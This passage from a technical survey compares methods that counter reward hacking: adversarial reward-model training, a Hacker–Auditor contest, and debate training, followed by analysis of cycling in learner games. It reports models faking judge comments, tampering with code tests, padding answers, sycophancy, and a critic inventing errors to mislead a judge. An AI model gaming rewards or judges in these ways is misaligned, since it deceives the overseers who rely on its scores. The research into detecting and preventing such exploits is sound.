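The method nevertheless worked well over a few rounds. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 compares answers to general instructions, it raised the length-corrected win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 23.1% to 54.1%. The same kind of policy training with a fixed reward model reached 47.2%, even though it used more prompts to train the policy. The reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. Nearly all of this gain came from reasoning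 questions, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. Shi and colleagues also used the retrained reward model to train a different language model, Mistral 7B, and got a better policy than with the original reward model.

These results suggest that the new answers were usually better, which is plausible when the initial reward model is good and the run is short. But in the first round of Wolf and colleagues' experiment, later policies eventually became much worse than earlier ones, so labelling their answers as preferred over earlier ones would have taught the reward model the wrong ranking. Shi and colleagues warn of overoptimisation if the rounds continue without limit.

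Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, retrain part of the reward model at every step, also without new outside labels. Within a group of answers to the same prompt, they train the reward model to widen the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. They also give it the policy's internal activations to help it follow changes in the policy. Together, these changes raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.9 to 6.1 points. If an exploit scores highest in its group, however, the update will treat it as the best answer, and the activations don't show whether the policy's new answers are good.

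### Keeping only the labels that agree with the outcome

Known answers can also filter the reward model's own labels. In *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer questions about very long documents. The policy must first quote the passages it relies on and then reason from them. A reward model scores the quotations from 1 to 5, and a separate language model checks the final answer against the known one. The total reward weights answer correctness at 0.6, evidence quality at 0.3 and adherence to the required format at 0.1.

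Every 20 training steps, the reward model retrains on recent cases in which its score matched the outcome. Either it gave the evidence a high score and the answer was correct, or it gave a low score and the answer was wrong.

The known answer is only an indirect check on these labels. A policy can quote an irrelevant passage and still guess correctly. If the reward model gave that passage a high score, the case passes the filter and training on it reinforces the mistake. The filter also discards every case in which the reward model gave a high score but the answer was wrong. Some of these cases combine good evidence with bad reasoning, so labelling them all as bad evidence would mislabel some. But they also include the reward model's clearest mistakes, which it is never trained to correct.

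In Guan and colleagues' tests, the version with a fixed reward model stopped improving after about step 50, while the full method kept improving. The reward model's accuracy at picking the best of six sets of quotations, as measured by overlap with reference evidence, rose from 69% to 74% over 60 steps. Across eight benchmarks, their strongest policy averaged 63.1%, compared with 59.2% for training on final answers alone and 58.0% before training.

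Three people then read the two trained policies' responses to 100 questions that both had answered correctly, without knowing which policy had written which response. They judged the quoted evidence sufficient for the answer in 97.3% of cases for the full method and 92.6% for training on final answers alone. This confirms that rewarding evidence improved its quality, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of retraining the reward model, because the policy trained on final answers had no reward for evidence.

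### Searching for failures on purpose

All these methods wait for ordinary policy training to run into the reward model's mistakes. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, look for them in advance. They train a separate adversarial policy to write answers that the target reward model likes and a second reward model dislikes. Write R₁ for the target's score and R₂ for the second model's, both rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. As long as R₁ is above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt, the adversarial policy earns

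R₁ − kR₂,

where k is between 8 and 12. Answers below that threshold earn a much lower reward.

With k = 10, an answer with R₁ = 1 and R₂ = −1 earns 11. The large weight on R₂ favors answers that the second model scores badly over answers that both models score well but to different degrees. The algorithm keeps the resulting answers with an unusually large gap between the two models' scores, pairs each with an ordinary answer that scores above average, and labels the adversarial one as worse. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the original human comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

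The label "worse" is a presumed negative, since nobody checks the individual pairs. Methods modelled on generative adversarial networks can mislabel good behaviour in this way, but here the search selects answers that a second model scores poorly. Bukharin and colleagues tested how often the label was right for three leading reward models. They asked four human annotators and two language models whether the adversarial answer was worse than the ordinary one. The annotators did not know which attack method had produced each answer.

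| Reward model under attack | Humans agreed | DeepSeek-R1 agreed | Llama 405B agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The attacks exposed a different weakness in each model. Skywork gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4 to answers without punctuation. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial answers could fool the language-model judge as well, which may explain the low 24%. The human figures are more reassuring, though by those figures up to about a fifth of the labels could be wrong for the harder targets. They also apply to existing reward models, whereas the adversarially retrained ones were smaller, with 8 billion parameters. In a simulation that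 treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, all the attacks on unseen prompts met a strict standard for a bad answer.

A policy trained against the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained against an ordinary reward model. Its best performance was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was later overoptimisation. About 1,000 adversarial examples gave the best results, and using more made the policy worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike. Two rounds of the procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

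The same work tests whether disagreement between two reward models can serve as a warning signal. The correlation between disagreement and true quality was only −0.05 on ordinary answers, but −0.70 on the adversarial answers, where disagreement was much larger. A penalty on disagreement would therefore mostly add noise among ordinary answers but could work well on extreme ones.

The search misses mistakes that the reward models share. If both models wrongly give an answer a score of 2, the adversarial policy earns 2 − 10 × 2 = −18, so training steers it away from that answer. The search finds errors like action B in the earlier example, where the models disagree, but misses errors like action C, where they agree. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when all the reward models are wrong together.

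### Training an auditor against a hacker

Exploits can also be recognised without a second reward model. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward model fixed and trains two opponents around it. The Hacker, a language model, learns to write answers that get high rewards and that the Auditor, a classifier, labels as genuine. The Auditor takes the reward model's internal activations as input and learns to distinguish the Hacker's answers from human-preferred answers in the original dataset. The idea is that a good answer and an exploit may get the same score for different reasons, which show up as different activations.

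After this contest, the Auditor stays fixed while an ordinary policy trains. The policy's reward is the reward model's score multiplied by Aᵞ, where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine. In a test where the reward model gave high scores to both genuine answers and known exploits, A averaged 0.82 for the genuine answers and 0.19 for the exploits. With γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.82 keeps about two thirds of its reward, and one with A = 0.19 keeps less than 4%.

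Beigi and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of exploit. In the sycophancy test, the policy can give up a correct answer when the user disagrees. In the length test, it can earn reward by padding its summaries. In the coding test, it can write a program that just returns the expected outputs, or tamper with the tests, instead of solving the problem. ROUGE-L measures a summary's overlap with a reference summary, and the hidden tests measure whether the code works.

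| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Without the Auditor | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 36.2% | 72.4% | 38.4% |
| Helpfulness | 41.3 | 76.8 | 77.2 |
| Average length, in tokens | 148 | 347 | 162 |
| ROUGE-L | 21.4 | 23.1 | 24.1 |
| Cheating on code | 4.2% | 61.3% | 19.6% |
| Problems solved, hidden tests | 28.5% | 34.2% | 35.8% |

The Auditor removed most of the exploitation without reducing the quality of the work. This is encouraging, because its labels rest on a stronger assumption than those of Bukharin and colleagues. Every answer from the Hacker is labeled an exploit, although the Hacker's reward does not require the answer to be bad. A better way of helping the user would therefore get the same label as a trick. Judging by the helpfulness scores, such errors seem to have done little harm in these tests.

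The Auditor is less useful against exploits unlike those it trained on. An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected padding fairly well, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but scored only 0.58 on cheating in code. Since the Auditor stops learning once the real policy starts training, a new kind of exploit that appears during that training may go undetected.

### Critics that have to make their case

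A critic doesn't have to assume that an unfamiliar answer is bad if an independent test can check its objection. Suppose a policy writes a program, and a critic names one input on which it expects the program to fail. Running the program on that input shows whether the critic is right. If the critic earns a reward only for confirmed failures, it gains nothing from vague complaints, and a new but correct program keeps its reward. Running one targeted test also takes much less compute than checking every input. The method still misses faults that the critic doesn't find or that the test can't detect, such as a misleading explanation of working code.

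Debate replaces this outside check with a judge that both sides try to persuade. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model at Google DeepMind to play two roles, Alice and Bob. Alice solves a mathematics problem, and Bob criticises the solution. The judge, a smaller, weaker language model that stays fixed during training, then decides eight times, independently, whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward.

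Kenton and colleagues used the problems' known answers only to measure results, which let them see when a rising reward no longer meant better mathematics.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, no critic | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Known answers as the reward | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising after her accuracy peaked and began to fall. She learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. A team without known answers can't tell when to stop training, so this stability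 matters more in practice than the two-point difference.

Some of this stability may come from slower training, since debate used a learning rate four times lower and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. That alone could delay the exploits, although it doesn't obviously explain the higher peak. Kenton and colleagues report that critics not trained alongside Alice performed no better than the judge alone, which suggests that the opponent has to adapt as the policy changes.

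Bob also learned to exploit the judge's preference for longer text. In early experiments without a limit on the length of his criticism, he wrote at great length and won almost every debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a shorter account of the same work by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, adds that accuracy collapsed in those runs. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error. Even with a limit, he sometimes used bold type and capital letters to insist that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

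Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some of this behaviour because a finished system would use only Alice's first answer. Bob challenges that answer during training, so he may argue against a correct solution as long as Alice learns to write better ones. But a dishonest, persuasive Bob can make the judge's verdicts wrong, and Alice then trains on those verdicts. In another test, Kenton and colleagues prompted both players to mislead a weakened judge. Alice soon ignored her instruction and solved the problems correctly, with a peak accuracy close to that of ordinary debate. Bob kept inventing errors that the judge believed.

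The weakened judge had no private reasoning and wrote fewer than 50 words per verdict. With this judge, letting Alice reply to Bob's criticism raised her accuracy to nearly that of a debate without replies under the stronger judge. The extra turn had not helped in early tests with the stronger judge.

Kenton and colleagues also tested Bob against known answers, using solutions from an Alice that no longer trained. He learned to classify the solutions accurately when they rewarded him for doing so, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing a noisy or stubborn judge to the correct verdict.

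## Cycling, instability and when the contest settles

When two learners train together, every update to one changes the problem the other is solving. This can lead to an arms race, in which each update closes the blind spot the policy is using and the policy then moves to another. A blind spot is any state and action where the model's overestimate, γG, exceeds the penalty, λu, so that the policy gains from it. An update closes a blind spot by correcting the prediction or raising u until γG − λu is zero or less. The race continues if the policy then moves to another blind spot, but a move to somewhere with a higher true return is ordinary learning.

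The contest can turn out in three ways. The learners can converge, where both stop changing because neither can improve its own objective. They can cycle endlessly, with the policy returning to blind spots that earlier updates had closed. Or the penalty learner can become over-cautious, lowering the value of useful actions along with bad ones until the policy does nothing useful, like the walking robot that stood still under a heavy penalty.

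### The game f = xy

A game in which each learner controls one number shows why cycling happens. Take two bad actions, C and E, that can both look good to the policy. Let x be how strongly the policy favors C over E (negative if it favors E), and let y be how much higher C scores than E. The policy gains f = xy, so it changes x to raise f, while the penalty learner changes y to lower f. At x = y = 0, neither can gain by changing its own number, so this point is the equilibrium.

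The slope of f is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. With step size η, the updates are

x ← x + ηy and y ← y − ηx.

If both learners update from the old values, the squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step. For η = 0.1 the factor is 1.01, so the distance itself grows by a factor of about 1.64 in 100 steps. The path spirals outward. While the policy favors C, the penalty learner lowers C's score until it falls below E's and the policy switches to E. The penalty learner then lowers E's score, which makes C look better again. At this step size each turn takes about 63 steps, and a smaller step size slows the spiral but doesn't stop it.

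The learners can also take turns, with the penalty learner responding to the policy's new x. Then x² + ηxy + y² stays constant, so the path is a nearly circular loop that neither grows nor shrinks. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) prove both results in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* and derive the same game from a Wasserstein GAN with a linear generator and discriminator. They point out that random noise in training does not cause the oscillation, so larger batches would not cure it. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) adds that alternating updates stay bounded only below a certain step size, which is 2 in this game.

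### A price for leaving the data

The adversarial models and critics described earlier cannot choose y freely, because their loss also rises when they contradict the recorded data. Adding (α/2)y² to f represents this price. The penalty learner now lowers xy + (α/2)y², and its update becomes

y ← y − η(x + αy).

With simultaneous updates, the squared distance now changes by an average factor of 1 − ηα + η² per step. This is below 1, so the game converges, when α is larger than η. At η = 0.1, the path still spirals outwards for α = 0.05 but spirals inwards for α = 0.5. (Above about α = 20, the penalty learner overshoots and the game becomes unstable again.)

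Generative adversarial networks show a similar pattern. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) analyses a simple example and finds that ordinary training does not always converge, even when it starts near the equilibrium. Training does converge with a zero-centred gradient penalty, which adds the squared slope of the discriminator to its loss. For a straight-line discriminator with slope y, this penalty is the y² term above. Adding random noise to the images also makes training converge.

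In offline learning, α is smallest where the contest most needs it to be large. For an action like C that nobody took, α is close to zero unless the network generalises from recorded actions. This is why RAMBO's value estimates could fall without limit.

Another restraint is to cap the size of the critic's weights. Cheng and colleagues found that this cap was crucial for stable training of ATAC, their adversarial critic, at every value of β, and that a softer penalty on large weights was less reliable. A cap prevents a blow-up but does not necessarily end the cycling. In the xy game, keeping y between −1 and 1 stops the spiral from growing, but the learners keep circling in a loop of roughly that size.

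### Which learner should be faster

Now give the policy a step size η_x and the penalty learner a step size η_y. With simultaneous updates the average factor becomes

1 − η_y(α − η_x).

The game converges only if the policy's step size is smaller than α. The penalty learner's step size affects only the speed of convergence, provided it is not large enough to overshoot. With α = 0.05 and a policy step size of 0.1, the path spirals outwards whatever the penalty learner's step size, but reducing the policy's step size to 0.01 makes it spiral inwards. If α is zero, the game does not converge for any choice of step sizes.

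Suppose the penalty learner is so fast that it always responds fully. It then sets y = −x/α, and substituting this into xy + (α/2)y² leaves the policy with

−x²/(2α).

This has a single peak at x = 0, so the policy faces an ordinary optimisation problem and settles there.

ATAC approximates this situation with a critic that learns 1,000 times faster than the policy. In ROMBRL, the adversarial dynamics model of Chen and colleagues, the model likewise learns fastest, followed by the multiplier that limits its departure from the data, and then the policy. They varied the learning rates of the model and the policy on one hopper dataset. When both were 0.01, the score collapsed to about 3.3, compared with 105.3 in their main experiment on that dataset. Scores were consistently high only when the model learned much faster than the policy, for example at rates of 0.01 and 0.0001 respectively.

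The faster learner doesn't have to be the one that opposes the policy. In *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020) studied a dynamics model trained only to fit real transitions from the current policy, much as in Ross and Bagnell's loop. The model and the policy don't oppose each other, but each changes the other's learning problem. Rajeswaran and colleagues compared four ways of updating the two on simulated robot tasks, including turning an object with a three-fingered claw and moving a pen in a 24-jointed hand.

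| Change in the policy per round | Change in the model per round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Nearly 100% success eventually, but slow and fluctuating |
| Large | Large | No consistent progress |
| Small | Large, fitted to the latest data | Nearly steady improvement, the fastest of the four |
| Large | Small, fitted to data from all rounds | Nearly steady improvement |

When the policy and the model both change a lot, the policy moves to states the model has not learned, and the model then changes before the policy can adapt to it. Progress was steady and efficient when one changed quickly and the other slowly.

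A fast opponent can also leave the policy without a useful training signal, which is why Wu and colleagues slowed the discriminator in their music system. A classifier that rejects everything with near certainty gives almost the same output whatever the policy does. In the xy game, by contrast, a fully trained opponent still gives the policy a direction to move in, since y = −x/α changes smoothly with x. The argument for a fast penalty learner therefore holds only if its response still varies with the policy's behaviour.

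### Anticipating the response

The policy can also take account of how the penalty learner will react. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, give the leader a gradient that includes this reaction, and ROMBRL builds on their method. In the xy game, the best response y = −x/α changes by −1/α for each unit of x, so the policy's slope becomes

y + (x + αy)·(−1/α) = −x/α.

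The two y terms cancel, which removes the circling. At α = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the policy's x shrinks by 20% at every step, no matter how far the penalty learner lags behind.

Extrapolation is a less demanding remedy. Each learner takes a trial step, measures the slopes there, then returns to its starting point and uses those slopes for the real step. Gidel and colleagues show that this multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 even without a penalty for leaving the data. They also give a version that reuses the slope from the previous trial, so it needs only one gradient computation per update. Techniques of this kind improved two standard image-quality scores by 4 to 6% over an earlier method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

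The table compares these updates from the same start, x = 1 and y = 0, with η = 0.1.

| Update | α | Distance from equilibrium after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0 | 1.64 |
| Simultaneous | 0.05 | 1.30 |
| Simultaneous | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Alternating | 0 | About 1 |
| Extrapolation | 0 | 0.61 |
| Policy anticipates the response | 0.5 | 0.004 |

Fiez and colleagues prove that when one learner's gain is the other's loss, the anticipating method can settle only at a local Stackelberg equilibrium. Ordinary simultaneous updates can settle at points that are not equilibria of any kind. In their tests on generative adversarial networks, anticipation removed the cycling and often reached a good solution at learning rates that can make simultaneous updates cycle.

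Their guarantee is local, so training has to start close enough to an equilibrium. The leader must also learn more slowly than the follower, and the follower's loss must curve upwards around its best response. In the xy game, this last condition requires α to be above zero, since otherwise the formula divides by zero. *Stackelberg Batch Policy Learning* (2023) applies the same leader and follower roles to offline learning and notes that its gradient-based rule relies on a soft form of pessimism.

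Anticipation adds nothing when the two objectives are exact opposites and the penalty learner has already responded fully, because x + αy is then zero. It helps when the penalty learner lags or the objectives are not exact opposites. Rajeswaran and colleagues left the anticipation term out of their practical algorithms and still got nearly steady improvement from the difference in speed between the two learners.

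The leader and follower setup also makes the leader's score a usable measure of training progress once the follower responds fully. In a general game, no single number measures progress. In the xy game with alternating updates, for instance, the policy's score rises and falls forever.

### When the opponent wins too completely

Stable training does not help if the opponent's best response leaves the policy nothing to learn. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated car to merge onto a highway while an adversary controlled how aggressively another car drove. The adversary was trained to minimise the merging car's reward and was updated three times for each policy update. After about 20 iterations, it had learned to block the lane before the merging car could enter. The policy's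 reward fell to its lowest possible value and stayed there, and the finished policy drove to the end of the ramp.

A faster adversary could not have fixed this, because an impossible task was the best answer to the goal it had. Huang and colleagues changed the goal to

w × (−the policy's return) + (1 − w) × (the best return possible in that environment).

A second agent, trained in the same environment, provides an estimate of the best possible return. With w = 0.5, the adversary maximises the gap between that return and the policy's, so it gains nothing from setting an impossible task. The car then learned to enter the middle lane and continue directly to the far lane, out of the other car's way.

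In a second task, landing a spacecraft whose engines respond late, policies trained with w at 0.4 or 0.5 were robust to the delays. Those trained at w = 0 were not, and those trained at 0.6 and 1.0 were too cautious. With w fixed at 0.5, anticipating the adversary's response also made training steadier than ordinary gradient updates did.

This adversary changes a simulator whose rules the experimenters know, so they can measure the best possible return. An offline dynamics model provides no such reference. If the model wrongly predicts that a useful action will lead to disaster, an agent trained in that model will also learn to avoid the action, and the gap will look small. Comparing the policy with a recorded one, as ATAC and ARMOR do, is a more practical safeguard offline.

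### Averages, checkpoints and the last policy

If the learners circle the equilibrium, their average position lies near it. Gidel and colleagues prove that with alternating updates in the xy game, the average's distance from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/(ηt) after t steps. With simultaneous updates, both the positions and their average diverge, because the spiral grows faster than averaging can cancel it.

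Real policies have limits that x does not, since the probability of an action can't fall below zero. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to games with such limits. It measures the total the two players could gain by switching to their best responses. For the averaged strategies, this gain shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps, provided that some equilibrium uses every available option with positive probability. The known rate for simultaneous updates is 1/√T. To cut the bound on this gain to a tenth, alternating updates need ten times as many steps and simultaneous updates need a hundred times as many. Earlier methods that reached the 1/T rate needed a form of extrapolation.

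The payoff in these games is linear in each player's strategy, but a neural network policy's payoff is not linear in its weights. Averaging the weights of two networks can also produce a policy unlike either of them. The equivalent of averaging strategies is a random mixture of policies, like Ross and Bagnell's. The theoretical version of ATAC also returns such a mixture.

The practical version returns a single policy, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the last policy has no guarantee. They therefore also reported the score of the best of nine checkpoints, saved every 100 epochs. The scores are medians over ten seeds.

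| Dataset | Last policy | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 85.6 | 102.8 |
| hopper-random | 17.5 | 31.8 |
| pen-human | 53.1 | 79.3 |
| walker2d-medium | 89.6 | 91.0 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 102.5 | 102.8 |

The gap was about 2 points or less on ten of the twelve walking and running datasets. The large gaps are consistent with a policy that keeps changing, but they don't prove it. The best of nine noisy scores tends to be high even without cycling, and Cheng and colleagues chose β separately for the two columns.

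Cheng and colleagues observed an actual cycle in another design. ATAC trains two critics, and many algorithms train the policy on whichever of the two gives the lower value. With this approach and a small β, the policy's loss oscillated between the critics. Training the policy on only one of them avoided the problem.

Choosing a checkpoint requires true returns, which here came from the simulator. The learned score would be a poor substitute because it can differ between points that are equally far from the equilibrium. On a circle of radius 1 in the xy game, f is highest at x = y ≈ 0.71, where the policy successfully exploits the overrated action, but that point is no closer to the equilibrium than any other on the circle.

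### Old data and stale rollouts

Keeping old data slows a learner down, which can prevent cycling. In Rajeswaran and colleagues' comparison, the slow model trained on data from every round, so each new batch changed it less as the pool grew. But when they changed the length of a robot's forearm halfway through training, the version that fitted its model to recent data recovered faster, because the pooled data still described the old arm. When they instead moved the goals to a different region, the version with the pooled data adapted faster, because its model was accurate over a wider area.

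Many algorithms store imagined transitions in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. Stored transitions remain a fair sample of a fixed model's predictions, but an adversarial model's predictions change, so its stored transitions go out of date even when the real environment stays the same.

Suppose the last five versions of the model predicted returns of 3.0, 2.4, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6 for action C, and the buffer holds equally many samples from each. A critic trained on the buffer learns the average, 1.8, and still ranks C above the familiar action A, whose return is 1.0. The latest model already ranks A above C. The buffer in effect slows the penalty learner's response, which works against stability.

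Chen and colleagues say that RAMBO overlooks this problem. In ROMBRL, the policy and the model train for several passes on fresh rollouts only. A mask drops a sample from the update once its probability has moved too far from its value when the rollout was made. The critic still uses old states and actions from the buffer, but it gets the reward and next state from the current model, so it can reuse stored data without outdated labels. Their published ablations don't test the mask separately, so its share of ROMBRL's improvement over RAMBO is unknown.

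### Does the contest have to end?

There is a simple argument that an arms race between the policy and the estimator must stop. Every exploit gets a true label, so the next refit trains the estimator to correct its mistake. The estimator can represent the truth, so it can correct this mistake without making another. It also retains earlier corrections, so the policy can't reuse an old exploit. The number of exploitable regions is finite, so if each round permanently closes at least one, the policy eventually runs out of exploits, and whatever still scores highest is actually good.

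The argument is sound in some simple cases. Suppose the return of an action is exactly a weighted sum of d known features, and the estimator finds weights that fit every outcome so far. It can be wrong only about an action whose features are not a linear combination of those already tried. Each exploit therefore adds a new independent direction to the data, and there are only d of these, so the contest ends after at most d exploits, or 26 if there are 26 features.

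The premise that the labels are true holds when the agent runs its policy in the real environment and records noise-free outcomes. It fails offline, where the policy's imagined visits have no outcomes to record. If those visits are presumed to be negatives, the contest may still settle, but the policy may be too cautious, so settling is not evidence that the labels were right.

If **the estimator cannot represent the truth**, the contest can go on forever, even with true labels and a perfect memory. For example, the earlier critic could represent only straight lines, with A, D and C at positions 0, 1 and 2. Suppose we add E at −1, with a true return of 0. The line through A and D gives C the highest prediction, so the policy tries C and gets 0. The best line through all three recorded points now slopes downwards and predicts 2 for E, although the previous line had correctly predicted 0. The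 policy tries E and also gets 0. After the critic is refitted with that result, C again has the highest prediction, at 0.9.

More data never leads the policy to D. A sloped line is always highest at one end, so the policy keeps returning to C and E. If the estimator stored a separate value for each action, the first visit to C would lower only C's value, and the policy would choose D next. Neural networks are far more flexible than a straight line, but they also share weights between actions, so correcting one prediction can raise another. In the straight-line example, the prediction errors on recorded data stay large, which in Ross and Bagnell's analysis indicates that the model class is too limited.

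A classifier trained on membership labels can lose a correction even when it is trained properly. In the earlier example, a fooling state had a D of 0.0099 while the policy visited it often. If the policy leaves and the classifier retrains only on current visits, D returns to 0.99 and the state becomes attractive again. Pooling visits from all rounds slows this but doesn't prevent it. If the policy visited the state in only one of ten equally weighted rounds, D is about 0.09, and if it visited in only one of 1,000, D is about 0.9. With membership labels, D depends on how often the policy visited the state, so it rises as those visits become a smaller share of the data. An outcome label describes the state itself, so an estimator with enough capacity can fit it however small its share.

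**A limited supply of exploits.** In a large state space, the number of regions is too high to be a useful limit. Dividing each of 21 state variables into ten intervals gives 10²¹ regions. The argument about features also gives no useful bound for a neural network with millions of parameters. The theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* implies that some wrongly ordered pair of policies will usually remain as long as the model is imperfect. The realistic hope is that the remaining errors become too small to matter or lie in states the policy never reaches during training.

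Rajeswaran and colleagues argue that this second possibility is often enough. A model that is accurate everywhere would require data from everywhere, which is often impossible to collect. Such a model may also be unnecessary, since driving a car well doesn't require an accurate model of every way it could tumble and crash. At an equilibrium of their game, the model predicts the current policy's outcomes well, and no other policy performs better in the model.

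Such an equilibrium may still be far from the best policy. Their bound on the shortfall has one term for imperfect planning and another for the model's error on the current policy's data. More computing and data can shrink both if the networks have enough capacity. A third term measures how differently the best policy would behave in the model and in reality. It can stay large forever, because nothing sends the agent to the states that policy would visit. If the model wrongly predicts a return of 0.5 for D, the policy settles on A, where the model's predictions are all correct, so neither learner changes.
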